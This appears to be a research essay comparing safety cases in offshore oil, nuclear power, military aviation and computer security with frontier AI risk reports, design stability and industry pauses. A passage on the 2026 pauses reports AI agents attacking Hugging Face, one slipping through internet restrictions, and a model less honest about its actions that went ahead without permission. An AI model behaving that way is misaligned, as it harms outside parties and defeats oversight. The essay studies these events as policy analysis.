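Companies can argue badly in a risk report too. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February report and wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged later. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who had started out sceptical, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming.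 This gives some support to Greenblatt's belief that this kind of document reveals bad news.

A risk report is less useful for choosing research. It can record that nobody has ruled out a danger without identifying the claims that would rule it out, so it doesn't give theorists specific claims to prove. Anthropic now uses risk reports to describe the danger and a separate published roadmap to set goals for reducing it.

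Karnofsky reserved safety cases for the new policy's recommendations to the whole industry. He doesn't think anyone yet knows enough to list the specific measures that would make much more capable systems safe. If governments suddenly wanted strong rules, he would therefore recommend something like drug approval, where each developer has to make the case that its risks are low. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post said the choice between the two kinds of document looks very different if somebody evaluates the safety case and can stop the research when safety is in doubt.

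## The view that safety cases need fewer preconditions if practised as engineers practise them

Since the 1990s, the regulator of British offshore oil has assessed each installation's safety case, and an operator who can't get a safety case accepted has to stop operating. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of this method without most of the practice. They don't think missing specifications rule out a safety case, because this style of regulation sets goals and lets the way of meeting them vary by product. But they insist that work on the safety case has to start when development starts and continue until the product goes out of use.

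### A method for unfamiliar products

In the British nuclear industry, plant operators had to argue that their plants were safe, and the licensing authority judged the arguments. This practice became formal in 1965, but *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces its roots to the 1950s. The theory came in the 1990s, when researchers at York and at Adelard, a safety consultancy, worked out how to set down such arguments explicitly. York's version became Goal Structuring Notation. Both groups wanted engineers to develop the argument alongside the system and maintain it while the system was in use.

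Habli and his co-authors describe a diagram from a 2007 British military standard, the McDermid Square, which shows when safety cases are most useful. One side represents how unfamiliar the problem is, and the other how unfamiliar the solution is. As either increases, the developer needs a more extensive argument, more evidence and more independent checking. They suggest that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference to the wheel-braking software of an ordinary airliner, but would reduce software-related incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They offer both as hypotheses, and say that testing them properly would be expensive.

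Frontier AI would fall in the quadrant where both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar. This supports the York view that the lack of fixed rules is a reason to use safety cases. It also means a developer without a specification needs more evidence than one with a good standard to follow.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. According to *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988* by FABIG, an industry group that shares research on fires and explosions, 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two men on a rescue vessel. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990.

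Cullen wanted operators to submit safety cases. He also wanted new rules on fire and explosion that set goals, whereas the rules in force in 1988 mostly prescribed solutions. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. They require an operator to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An engineer quoted in SOE's *Piper Alpha 20 years on* thought HSE's new offshore division was much more competent.

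To argue that a platform could withstand a gas explosion, an operator had to say how strong the explosion might be, and nobody knew. *Blast and Fire Engineering Project for Topside Structures Phase 2* (Tolloczko and Selby, 1995) reports that designers often asked experts what load to design for, and the experts couldn't answer. Every platform had a different layout, and nobody had tested an explosion at full scale. Some experts suggested that their predictions were accurate to within about 10%, but nobody knew where that figure came from. A report published by HSE (1992) had already warned designers not to rely on any single method where the predicted value was critical.

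Three HSE assessors found signs of much larger errors when they reviewed about 250 safety cases. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, give an example in which a simple model predicted a pressure of 0.5 bar, about half atmospheric pressure. A model that could represent small pipes and cable trays predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6. Small obstacles make the gas flow more turbulent, so it burns faster, but many of the simple methods were based on experiments with only fairly large obstacles.

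Operators also disagreed about damage. Some safety cases assumed that an explosion pressure of 0.6 bar would almost completely wreck a module, a section of the platform that holds equipment. Others claimed no significant damage below 1 bar. An operator who combined the optimistic figures could therefore conclude that a module would survive an explosion that might be several times stronger than needed to destroy it.

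### The explosions at Spadeadam

These comparisons set one model against another. To compare the models with real explosions, ten oil and gas companies and HSE agreed to spend £3,750,064 on full-scale tests. British Gas built a steel rig 28 metres long, 12 wide and 8 high at Spadeadam, its test site in Cumbria. The designers expected pressures of up to 4 bar. In the core programme, the engineers set off twelve explosions, varying the number of obstacles, the openness of the walls, the point of ignition and the use of water sprays. The project also included fire tests in Cumbria and Norway.

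The developers of the prediction models had to forecast the results before testing started. They would then receive some of the measurements, adjust their models, and predict an experiment whose results they hadn't seen. Tolloczko and Selby expected the size of the adjustments to indicate how far anyone could trust the models outside the range of their data. UK AISI's proposed blind tests of alignment methods would also prevent anyone from fitting the answer to a known result.

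The tests showed that some layouts produced high pressures, and that water sprays could reduce them significantly if started before ignition. FABIG's *BFETS Phase 3a* reports that HSE responded by seeking more data on what caused the high pressures and how to reduce them, for example by opening up the outer walls. HSE paid for 45 more test explosions in 1997 and 1998.

This looks like productive steering. The SOE article says that the industry went on to develop structures that could better withstand such explosions. The results also remained useful for later designs, since DNV's *EXSIM validation*, from a company that certifies and tests industrial equipment, uses tests from the later phases to check explosion software. But the order of events makes it harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the safety case regulations:

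| Date | Regulation | Research |
|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | | Phase 1 starts to collect existing knowledge |
| November 1990 | Cullen reports | |
| January 1992 | | Proposal for full-scale tests (Phase 2) |
| 24 May 1993 | | Eleven funders meet to agree the programme |
| 31 May 1993 | Safety case regulations take effect | |
| May 1995 | | First full-scale explosion test |
| 30 November 1995 | Deadline for existing installations to have an accepted safety case | |
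| 1997 | | Phase 2 ends and HSE's further tests begin |

The research started before Cullen had recommended anything, so the disaster itself probably prompted it. The regulations then gave companies a continuing reason to fund it and let HSE see all their methods at once, which made the weak points easier to spot.

The deadline for existing installations also fell in the middle of the explosion tests, so HSE had to decide on those installations without the full results. Brighton and colleagues explain that an operator didn't need the best possible model and could instead try to show that a stronger explosion than predicted would not greatly increase the overall risk. This let HSE decide while the research continued. It worked partly because designers can often leave room to strengthen a platform later, so research that arrives after the first decision can still be used.

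### What the offshore regulator could rely on

Offshore designs were stable only in a limited sense, since platforms differed from one another and floating production vessels were just coming into use. The research remained useful because it was about how burning gas behaves among pipes and walls, which doesn't change when a company designs a new platform.

The specification was also incomplete, because the regulations set a goal but gave no figure for the explosion a platform had to survive. Operators had to set performance standards for their own equipment, such as how much water a spray system must deliver, how often it can be out of action, and whether it would still work after an explosion. The industry wrote guidance on this in consultation with HSE. The best support for the York view is that these detailed requirements came out of the safety work and didn't have to exist beforehand.

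However, the approver had to be competent. HSE used four technical units, one of which specialised in process safety, fire and explosions. Its assessors noticed when operators used a method outside its limits. For example, one common method for drilling rigs was valid only for wall panels that gave way at less than 0.02 bar, but operators had applied it to walls that failed at 0.2 to 0.4 bar. HSE could then ask for more work, which sometimes led operators to change their safety arrangements.

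HSE could also compare the arguments with experience. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are rare, but a platform typically has a few gas or oil leaks a year. An assessor can therefore check whether a predicted number of leaks is realistic, and some operators had to raise their predictions after such checks. HSE and the industry also set up a shared database of leaks to improve the comparison. To make a similar comparison, frontier AI developers would need a minor event that happens often enough to be counted and is relevant to the rare disaster.

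Even with these advantages, problems remained after acceptance. Brighton and colleagues complained that operators buried important assumptions, such as the need to keep vents clear, in technical appendices, and doubted that anyone on the platform would then maintain those conditions. In 2007, Lloyd's List's *HSE sounds alarm over UK offshore rig safety standards* reported that a three-year study had condemned the standards of North Sea operators. Major injuries did fall, from 75 in 1998/9 to 45 in 2007/8 according to Offshore Technology, but most of these came from causes such as slips and machinery. HSE still worried that the industry had become less vigilant about major accidents.

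### What the York group thinks AI researchers left out

AI researchers justify using safety cases on the grounds that other industries have used them successfully. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reason holds only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques those industries used. Otherwise, they say, people should stop calling the exercise a safety case and describe it as presenting safety evidence when a model is released.

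Feakins and colleagues mainly object that many AI safety cases start too late, with developers arguing that a finished model is safe to release because they tested it and found nothing dangerous. They say an aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, rather than because it didn't crash in testing. Tests, such as simulated bird strikes, check some of those decisions. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include whether to remove information about weapons from the training data and whether to build a design whose reasoning people can't read. A developer can't easily revisit either decision just before release.

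Feakins and colleagues also think AI researchers are inconsistent about hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. Clymer and colleagues, for example, defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal in some situations becomes a hazard only when somebody can foresee enough deaths, or only if it is also superintelligent and scheming, and who would decide. In ordinary safety engineering, people list the hazards first, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest. Someone responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the company keeps a record of each step.

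Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also suggests that a more systematic approach than the companies' current one would increase assurance. He tried the hazard analysis technique STPA on a threat from the field of AI control and identified ways in which losses could occur.

Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that could help someone make weapons. The developer can't completely remove the relevant information from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse, then adds further safeguards for the requests that still get through. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so the person responsible for the risk has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

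The example makes the developer's decisions easier to follow, but doesn't set a limit on the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty. In other industries, developers can derive detailed requirements from the obligations in regulations and standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent. They also note that if human extinction counts as infinite harm, any chance of it looks unacceptable. They propose using the British principle that a company must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they achieve. Offshore operators could make that comparison more easily because they could count leaks and estimate how much a safety measure would help. Developers have no comparable frequency for scheming.

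The criticism about timing also applies to some AI safety cases more than others. It fits an argument that a model is harmless because it failed a set of dangerous-capability tests. It fits UK AISI's debate sketch less well, because that sketch relies on training both before and during use. However, the sketch covers only one hazard, which is narrow by offshore standards.

### Whether the method works in the industries that use it

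Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineering professor, is a prominent critic of safety cases within safety engineering. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), first circulated in 2011. Her best-known objection concerns confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI safety cases.

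Leveson's objection applies to regulators as well as companies. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as suggesting that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the outlook of those presenting it. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked why the same thing didn't happen in civil aviation, where the regulator relies on engineers who check compliance on its behalf. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety case regulators, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. These are impressions from experience, as is much of the evidence on the other side.

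The 1995 offshore review is slightly better evidence. HSE's assessors criticised the operators' models, their leak estimates and the logic connecting one step to the next, so they had not simply adopted the operators' outlook. But they were describing their own work, and HSE had just gained new specialists and a recent disaster had focused everyone's attention. A regulator without new specialists or a recent disaster might behave more as Leveson expects.

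Habli and his York co-authors take her criticism seriously. They say the common objection that companies only write safety cases at the end of development rests on a false premise, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also say that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. The main review they cite, published by NASA in 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews, and the success stories people mention are little more than detailed anecdotes. Better evidence is hard to get because accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and nobody builds the same aircraft twice with different safety methods. Most other safety methods also lack strong evidence, but some critics think companies would do better to spend the money on following detailed standards for their industry.

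Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper arguing that AI researchers should practise safety cases properly. The two positions are compatible, because a method can be worth using before anyone has measured its benefits. But the 2020 paper weakens the argument from precedent. If nobody has shown that well-made safety cases prevent accidents, AI researchers who copied the engineers exactly would gain a more developed practice without much evidence that it works.

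Leveson and the York group agree more than this dispute suggests. Leveson's slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* say that safety work is often poor value, partly because it starts too late and because people concentrate on compliance instead of building safety in. Feakins and colleagues say much the same about AI. Leveson also developed the hazard analysis technique that Mylius applied to AI control. Leveson and the York group mainly disagree about whether having to write a safety argument helps people do this work or distracts them from it.

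### Nimrod

Both sides can cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him as saying that the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

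The Nimrod had several of the advantages that frontier AI lacks. It was an old design, so evidence about the aircraft wasn't going out of date. The team had time and an outside adviser, and the aircraft had been flying for 30 years. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the long service record did harm, because the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. A record like this can't rule out a fault that rarely causes a fire. It is much more useful as evidence when people examine the faults and near misses in it, as HSE did with leaks, than when they only observe that nothing terrible has happened.

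Hopkins pointed out that nobody outside the ministry had to accept the safety case. QinetiQ's involvement didn't make up for that. The aircraft therefore lacked what seems to have mattered most offshore, an approver with its own specialists who could send back a bad argument. The ministry was also being reorganised and having its funding cut in the years when the team was preparing the safety case, as Haddon-Cave mentioned in a speech at the *Piper 25* conference, and his report blamed failures of leadership, culture and priorities.

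Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. If so, the fault lay in how people carried out the method, as the York group would say. But he also found serious shortcomings in many other military safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he concluded the military system had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. If the same faults appear across many teams, it is harder to blame only the people who wrote one bad document.

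Haddon-Cave still saw value in safety cases. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. His review did propose changing the format from a safety case to a "risk case", which anticipated part of the later argument about AI risk reports. Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

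## Whether designs hold still long enough for research to count

The Nimrod's safety case took four years to write, and the aircraft was still flying when the work ended. No AI model has stayed at the frontier for anywhere near four years.

Design stability and lead time are easier to judge together, by comparing how long the research takes with how long the design stays in use. If a question takes ten years to answer and the design lasts forty, people can use the answer for thirty. If it takes three years and the design lasts one, the answer arrives after the design is out of use. Dividing research time by design life gives 0.25 in the first case and 3 in the second, and research about a particular design is useful only when the ratio is below one.

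In practice the ratio is harder to work out. An approver can sometimes decide before the research is finished by demanding a wide safety margin. It is also unclear what counts as "the design", since research on one nuclear plant may apply to every plant of that type, or to any system in which water boils. Both complications arose in the American dispute over emergency cooling.

### The emergency cooling dispute

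Most American power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency core cooling system has to pump in more water. If the water arrives too late, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, react with steam. This reaction gives off more heat and makes the cladding brittle, and eventually the fuel melts.

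In the early 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of about 500 megawatts, and within a few years they were ordering ones of more than 1,000. A bigger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, so regulators could no longer assume that the building around the reactor would contain a melted core, and the emergency cooling had to work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had paid for some tests, but according to *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018), it had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own systems.

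In February 1971 the AEC adopted design criteria, one of which required "abundant emergency core cooling" without giving a figure. Around the same time, engineers at the AEC's test site in Idaho were experimenting with Semiscale, a small model reactor with a simulated pipe break. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but the AEC had much less reason to assume they would work.

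The AEC issued interim criteria on 29 June 1971, effective immediately. The court record in Environmental Law Reporter (1975) quotes the AEC's explanation that the new information came from the industry's design changes and the Semiscale tests. The AEC hoped to settle the matter quickly and quietly, but critics of nuclear power raised it in hearings on new plants, and in January 1972 the AEC had to open a public hearing on the criteria. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees.

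The sessions lasted until July 1973. Daniel Ford testified that when he met staff at the government's own laboratories, he was surprised by how many disagreed with the AEC's official position. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) reproduces his testimony. The regulatory staff proposed a rule in April 1973, and the AEC announced its decision that December.

The rule, which the AEC published in January 1974, made up for missing knowledge with caution. An applicant had to calculate what would happen after a pipe break and show that the cladding would stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The calculation had to use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more decay heat than the standard tables gave, so the plant would be safer than calculated if actual conditions were less severe.

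This caution was expensive. *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor safety by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, reports that some manufacturers made significant changes to their fuel and one utility closed an older plant instead of upgrading it. Plants had meanwhile kept running under the interim criteria. Opponents asked the AEC to shut down 20 of them or reduce their power, but it refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975).

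Much of the most important research came after the rule. The AEC greatly increased its research budget after the hearings, and in the late 1970s and 1980s the Idaho laboratory staged pipe breaks in LOFT, a reactor built for the purpose. In 1988 the regulator relaxed the rule to let companies calculate what would realistically happen, as long as they accounted for the uncertainty in their estimates.

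Seventeen years passed between the Semiscale results and the relaxed rule. The research was still useful because a US reactor licence runs for 40 years, and by the mid-1970s the main manufacturers had settled on their own versions of two types, both cooled by ordinary water. Emergency cooling varied considerably between older and newer plants, but the regulator could order changes to a plant that was already running, a practice called backfitting. Research that arrived years after a plant opened could therefore still make it safer. By 1976 the regulator had required 64 safety upgrades at Humboldt Bay, a California plant that started up in 1962.

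The AEC had also wasted some of its lead time. The large reactors were on order well before 1971, but safety research had to compete for money with more popular work on new reactors. Press reports alleged that the agency had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history doesn't settle whether that was true, but it reports that the staff lacked important research when they drafted the criteria. When Congress split up the AEC, it gave the new regulator a legally protected research office.

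### The Orange Book

Around the same time, the US military was asking for a different kind of assurance. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015), who had reviewed the document, traces it to a problem with shared computers. By 1970 the Air Force's transport command wanted to process classified information on a machine that people without security clearance would also use. A Defense Department task force had just concluded that existing technology couldn't do this safely.

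In 1972 a panel of experts proposed a reference monitor, a part of the computer system that checks every attempt to reach information, protects itself from interference, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The Air Force began building one, but the funding collapsed in 1976. Other defence agencies kept funding secure operating systems, and in the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to set criteria that commercial products could meet instead of having contractors build special ones.

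The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, came out in August 1983. NIST (1985), the US standards agency, dates the final version 26 December 1985. The criteria sorted products into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, which required a formal specification (a mathematical description of the design) and a proof that the design obeyed the security rules. Earlier drafts had included a higher class that required proofs about the program code itself.

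The government's computer security centre expected companies to start in a low class and work their way up. Lipner finds signs in conference papers from the 1980s that several were developing high-security products. But out of 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were in the top three classes, and four of those were in A1:

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1 and C2 (ordinary access controls) | 33 |
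| B1 (labels for classified information) | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | 11 |
| A1 (verified design) | 4 |

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. That year Digital Equipment cancelled the evaluation of its secure system for VAX machines, and no other major computer maker attempted one at that level.

Lipner mainly blames a lack of customers. Digital cancelled its product because the market was too small, and commercial buyers did not want the controls the Orange Book treated as essential. Government buyers were too few to change how companies built computers. A bank could buy whatever computer it liked, whereas every nuclear power plant needed an AEC licence. The Orange Book might have failed for this reason even if it had appeared in 1973.

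The delay seems to have made things worse, because people started using computers differently. In the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, one of the contributors, says the classes were explicitly about standalone machines, and networks were about to become normal. The security rules prevented a program from writing classified information anywhere that a person with lower clearance could read it, which suited a single shared computer fairly well. But when the Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military email system that followed the same rules, it was almost unusable. Under such rules, someone who had just read a secret message couldn't simply send an unclassified reply. Designers could make exceptions for trusted programs, but the exceptions undermined the mathematics.

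Evaluators accepted some of the resulting products, so the research did inform safety decisions. But very little of it carried over to later designs, and Lipner thinks the Orange Book led a significant part of the security research community into dead ends. He gives it some credit for access controls that are now common, but thinks companies might have added them anyway. The scheme's American successor stopped evaluating whole operating systems in 2014 because the benefit didn't justify the cost.

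### How many years it has taken

The table below adds the offshore explosion tests and the revisions of DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on showing that aircraft software is safe.

| What people needed | Counted from | Until | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cautious rule for emergency cooling | 1971, Semiscale results | 1974 | 3 |
| A realistic method for emergency cooling | 1971, Semiscale results | 1988 | 17 |
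| Criteria for computers holding secrets | 1970, Air Force request | 1983 | 13 |
| Full-scale data on offshore explosions | 1988, Piper Alpha | 1997 | 9 |
| First revision of DO-178 | 1982 | 1985 | 3 |
| Second revision of DO-178 | 1985 | 1992 | 7 |
| Third revision of DO-178 | 1992 | 2011 | 19 |

The starting dates are debatable. The count for cooling could reasonably start in the mid-1960s, when the large reactors were ordered, which would add about five years to both rows. The case with the shortest time for new safety evidence, three years, also produced the least knowledge, because the AEC's staff wrote that rule without the research they wanted.

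For the nineteen years between the last two versions of DO-178, companies developing software and researchers inventing tests could work towards the same text. Slow revision can be frustrating, but it also gives research a fixed target.

### How quickly frontier models change

Frontier AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra but dropped the plan before GPT-6 Astra was a month old. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and thought the release cycle had become too fast.

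No company keeps the lead for long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that only a few months usually separate the American frontier companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). People go on using a model after it loses the lead, so evidence about it keeps some value for a while, but the dangerous new abilities are likely to appear in its successors.

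METR has tried to measure how fast those abilities grow. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Over a three-year study, doubling every seven months would multiply the length by about 35, and doubling every four months would multiply it by about 500. If the study began with a model capable of one-hour tasks, models at its end could do tasks that take a person a week or, at the faster rate, several months. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors.

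If a model's design life is a few months, even a one-year study of that model takes at least twice as long as the design lasts. The ratio of study time to design life is lower for the parts of an AI system that change more slowly.

The behaviour that training produces seems to change fastest. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, where it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. Evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaved acceptably would therefore have been a poor guide to a model due out within weeks. Safety evidence for aircraft and reactors can also go out of date, but a regulator would normally expect the next version to be at least as safe as the last.

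The base model, which comes out of the first and most expensive stage of training, can last longer than a single release. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and for later GPT-6 models, so a study of that base could apply to several releases. Training methods change as well. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now checks significant advances in its algorithms for safety, and for their effect on monitoring, before using them in training. Anthropic therefore presumably expects such advances while it is still working on its safeguards.

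The equipment around the model may last longest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity at each step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI applied it to every model above a certain level of capability whenever the model used tools in training or testing. The company probably has to recalibrate the detectors for each model, but it doesn't have to redesign the system. Isolated networks and restricted access can also outlast the models they contain. But in OpenAI's experience, monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, so even this equipment needs continued research.

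### What the companies' pauses bought

In 2026 AI companies began to slow down deliberately. OpenAI was first, after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it suspended training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself, and expand monitoring, and said this caused significant costs and delays.

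In September, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry. He thought this had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models extremely useful for alignment research. Slowing down might provide "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and he believed that using this time well could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

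Later that month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By the end of November, the company was describing the pause as a competitive sacrifice. The Greek site Infocom, citing a TechCrunch report, says TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force, but does not report a reply.

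Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei said the company had put off pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Models already on sale weren't affected. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models.

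Most of this time is going into engineering. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Six weeks is long enough for a company to apply methods it already has, but the shortest research period in the table was three years. The staff changes may matter more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving over 100 more. If they stay in those areas after January, they could both shorten the research and delay the next model.

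Outsiders also have trouble checking what the delay amounts to. The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one generation and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. The Tech Trenches post still argues that something moved, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

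Greenblatt had expected companies not to pause alone without very clear evidence of danger. OpenAI's pauses fit that prediction, since both followed misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic's delay fits less well, because it followed no incident at the company. But Greenblatt was thinking of a pause lasting years. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, which suggests the companies are far from considering a longer pause on their own. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

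Legislation could produce longer delays. The Tech Trenches post says that Amodei wants every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. According to Infocom, OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry would raise as confidence in safety methods grew. This comes closer to holding designs still because researchers would have longer to study models of roughly equal ability, though companies could still change everything else about them.

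It would also need a reliable measure. OpenAI suggests relying partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

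Governments would also have to act unusually fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and writes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The reactor cooling hearings alone took eighteen months, and they concerned a single system in a kind of reactor that hardly changed during that time.

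### Questions that may outlive any model

UK AISI's sketch is about a training method, though, and a method can outlast the models it trains. Debate dates from 2018. Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and researchers were still working on it in 2025, after several generations of models. If the right unit is the method, the design has already lasted seven years, and the ratio looks much more like a reactor's.

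Amodei's comparison with bacteria doesn't contradict this, because he was talking about experiments. An early start helps more with theory than with experiments. In 2018 theorists could prove things about ideal debaters without a model that could argue well, but finding out whether real models would debate honestly or hold back their best arguments had to wait for models capable of doing either.

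The safety case in Buhl and colleagues' sketch contains both kinds of work. A proof that honest debaters can win under certain assumptions will hold for any future model that satisfies them. Research on human judges' biases should also last, since people change much more slowly than software, although a cleverer debater might find a bias that nobody had studied. But evidence that a model's training has converged, and that the model wasn't avoiding some of its best moves, has to come from that model.

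Similarly, engineers working on emergency cooling learned how water and steam behave after a pipe breaks, and each applicant then had to apply this knowledge to its own plant. The researchers also had to deal with scale, since Semiscale was so much smaller than a power reactor that nobody knew how far to trust its results. Alignment researchers who test debate on today's models will have the same problem when they apply the results to more capable ones, and they don't have an equivalent of the well-understood physics that helped engineers apply LOFT's results to a full-sized plant.

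The Orange Book shows the risk of relying only on a method's durability. The mathematics of its security rules remained valid, but companies stopped building the kind of product the rules described. Debate would also fall out of use if developers found a cheaper way to train capable models and nobody could require them to use debate.

If developers adopt debate, every new model will still need its own measurements. At present release rates, a company would have a few weeks to make them, unless an approver could hold the model back until they were done.

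## Whether anyone has written down what must be shown

A few weeks might be enough to measure a new model if everyone already agreed on what to measure and which results were good enough. A specification records that agreement. It replaces a vague goal, such as "the aircraft should be pleasant to fly", with a requirement that someone who distrusts the designer can check.

In aviation, the specification has sometimes come before the research and sometimes after it, though people who call for certification often assume it comes first. American engineers spent about 25 years finding out what pilots wanted from an aircraft's controls before they could turn that into general requirements. For aircraft software, the industry wrote a strict testing rule first, and much of the research on whether the rule was any good came later.

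### What pilots wanted

The first example comes from *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) by Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering. In 1918 pilots described aircraft as heavy or tricky, but they didn't always agree about flying qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can control an aircraft. Some valued stability, which returns an aircraft to steady flight after a gust without the pilot acting, while others found very stable aircraft sluggish. These opinions gave designers little they could use in calculations.

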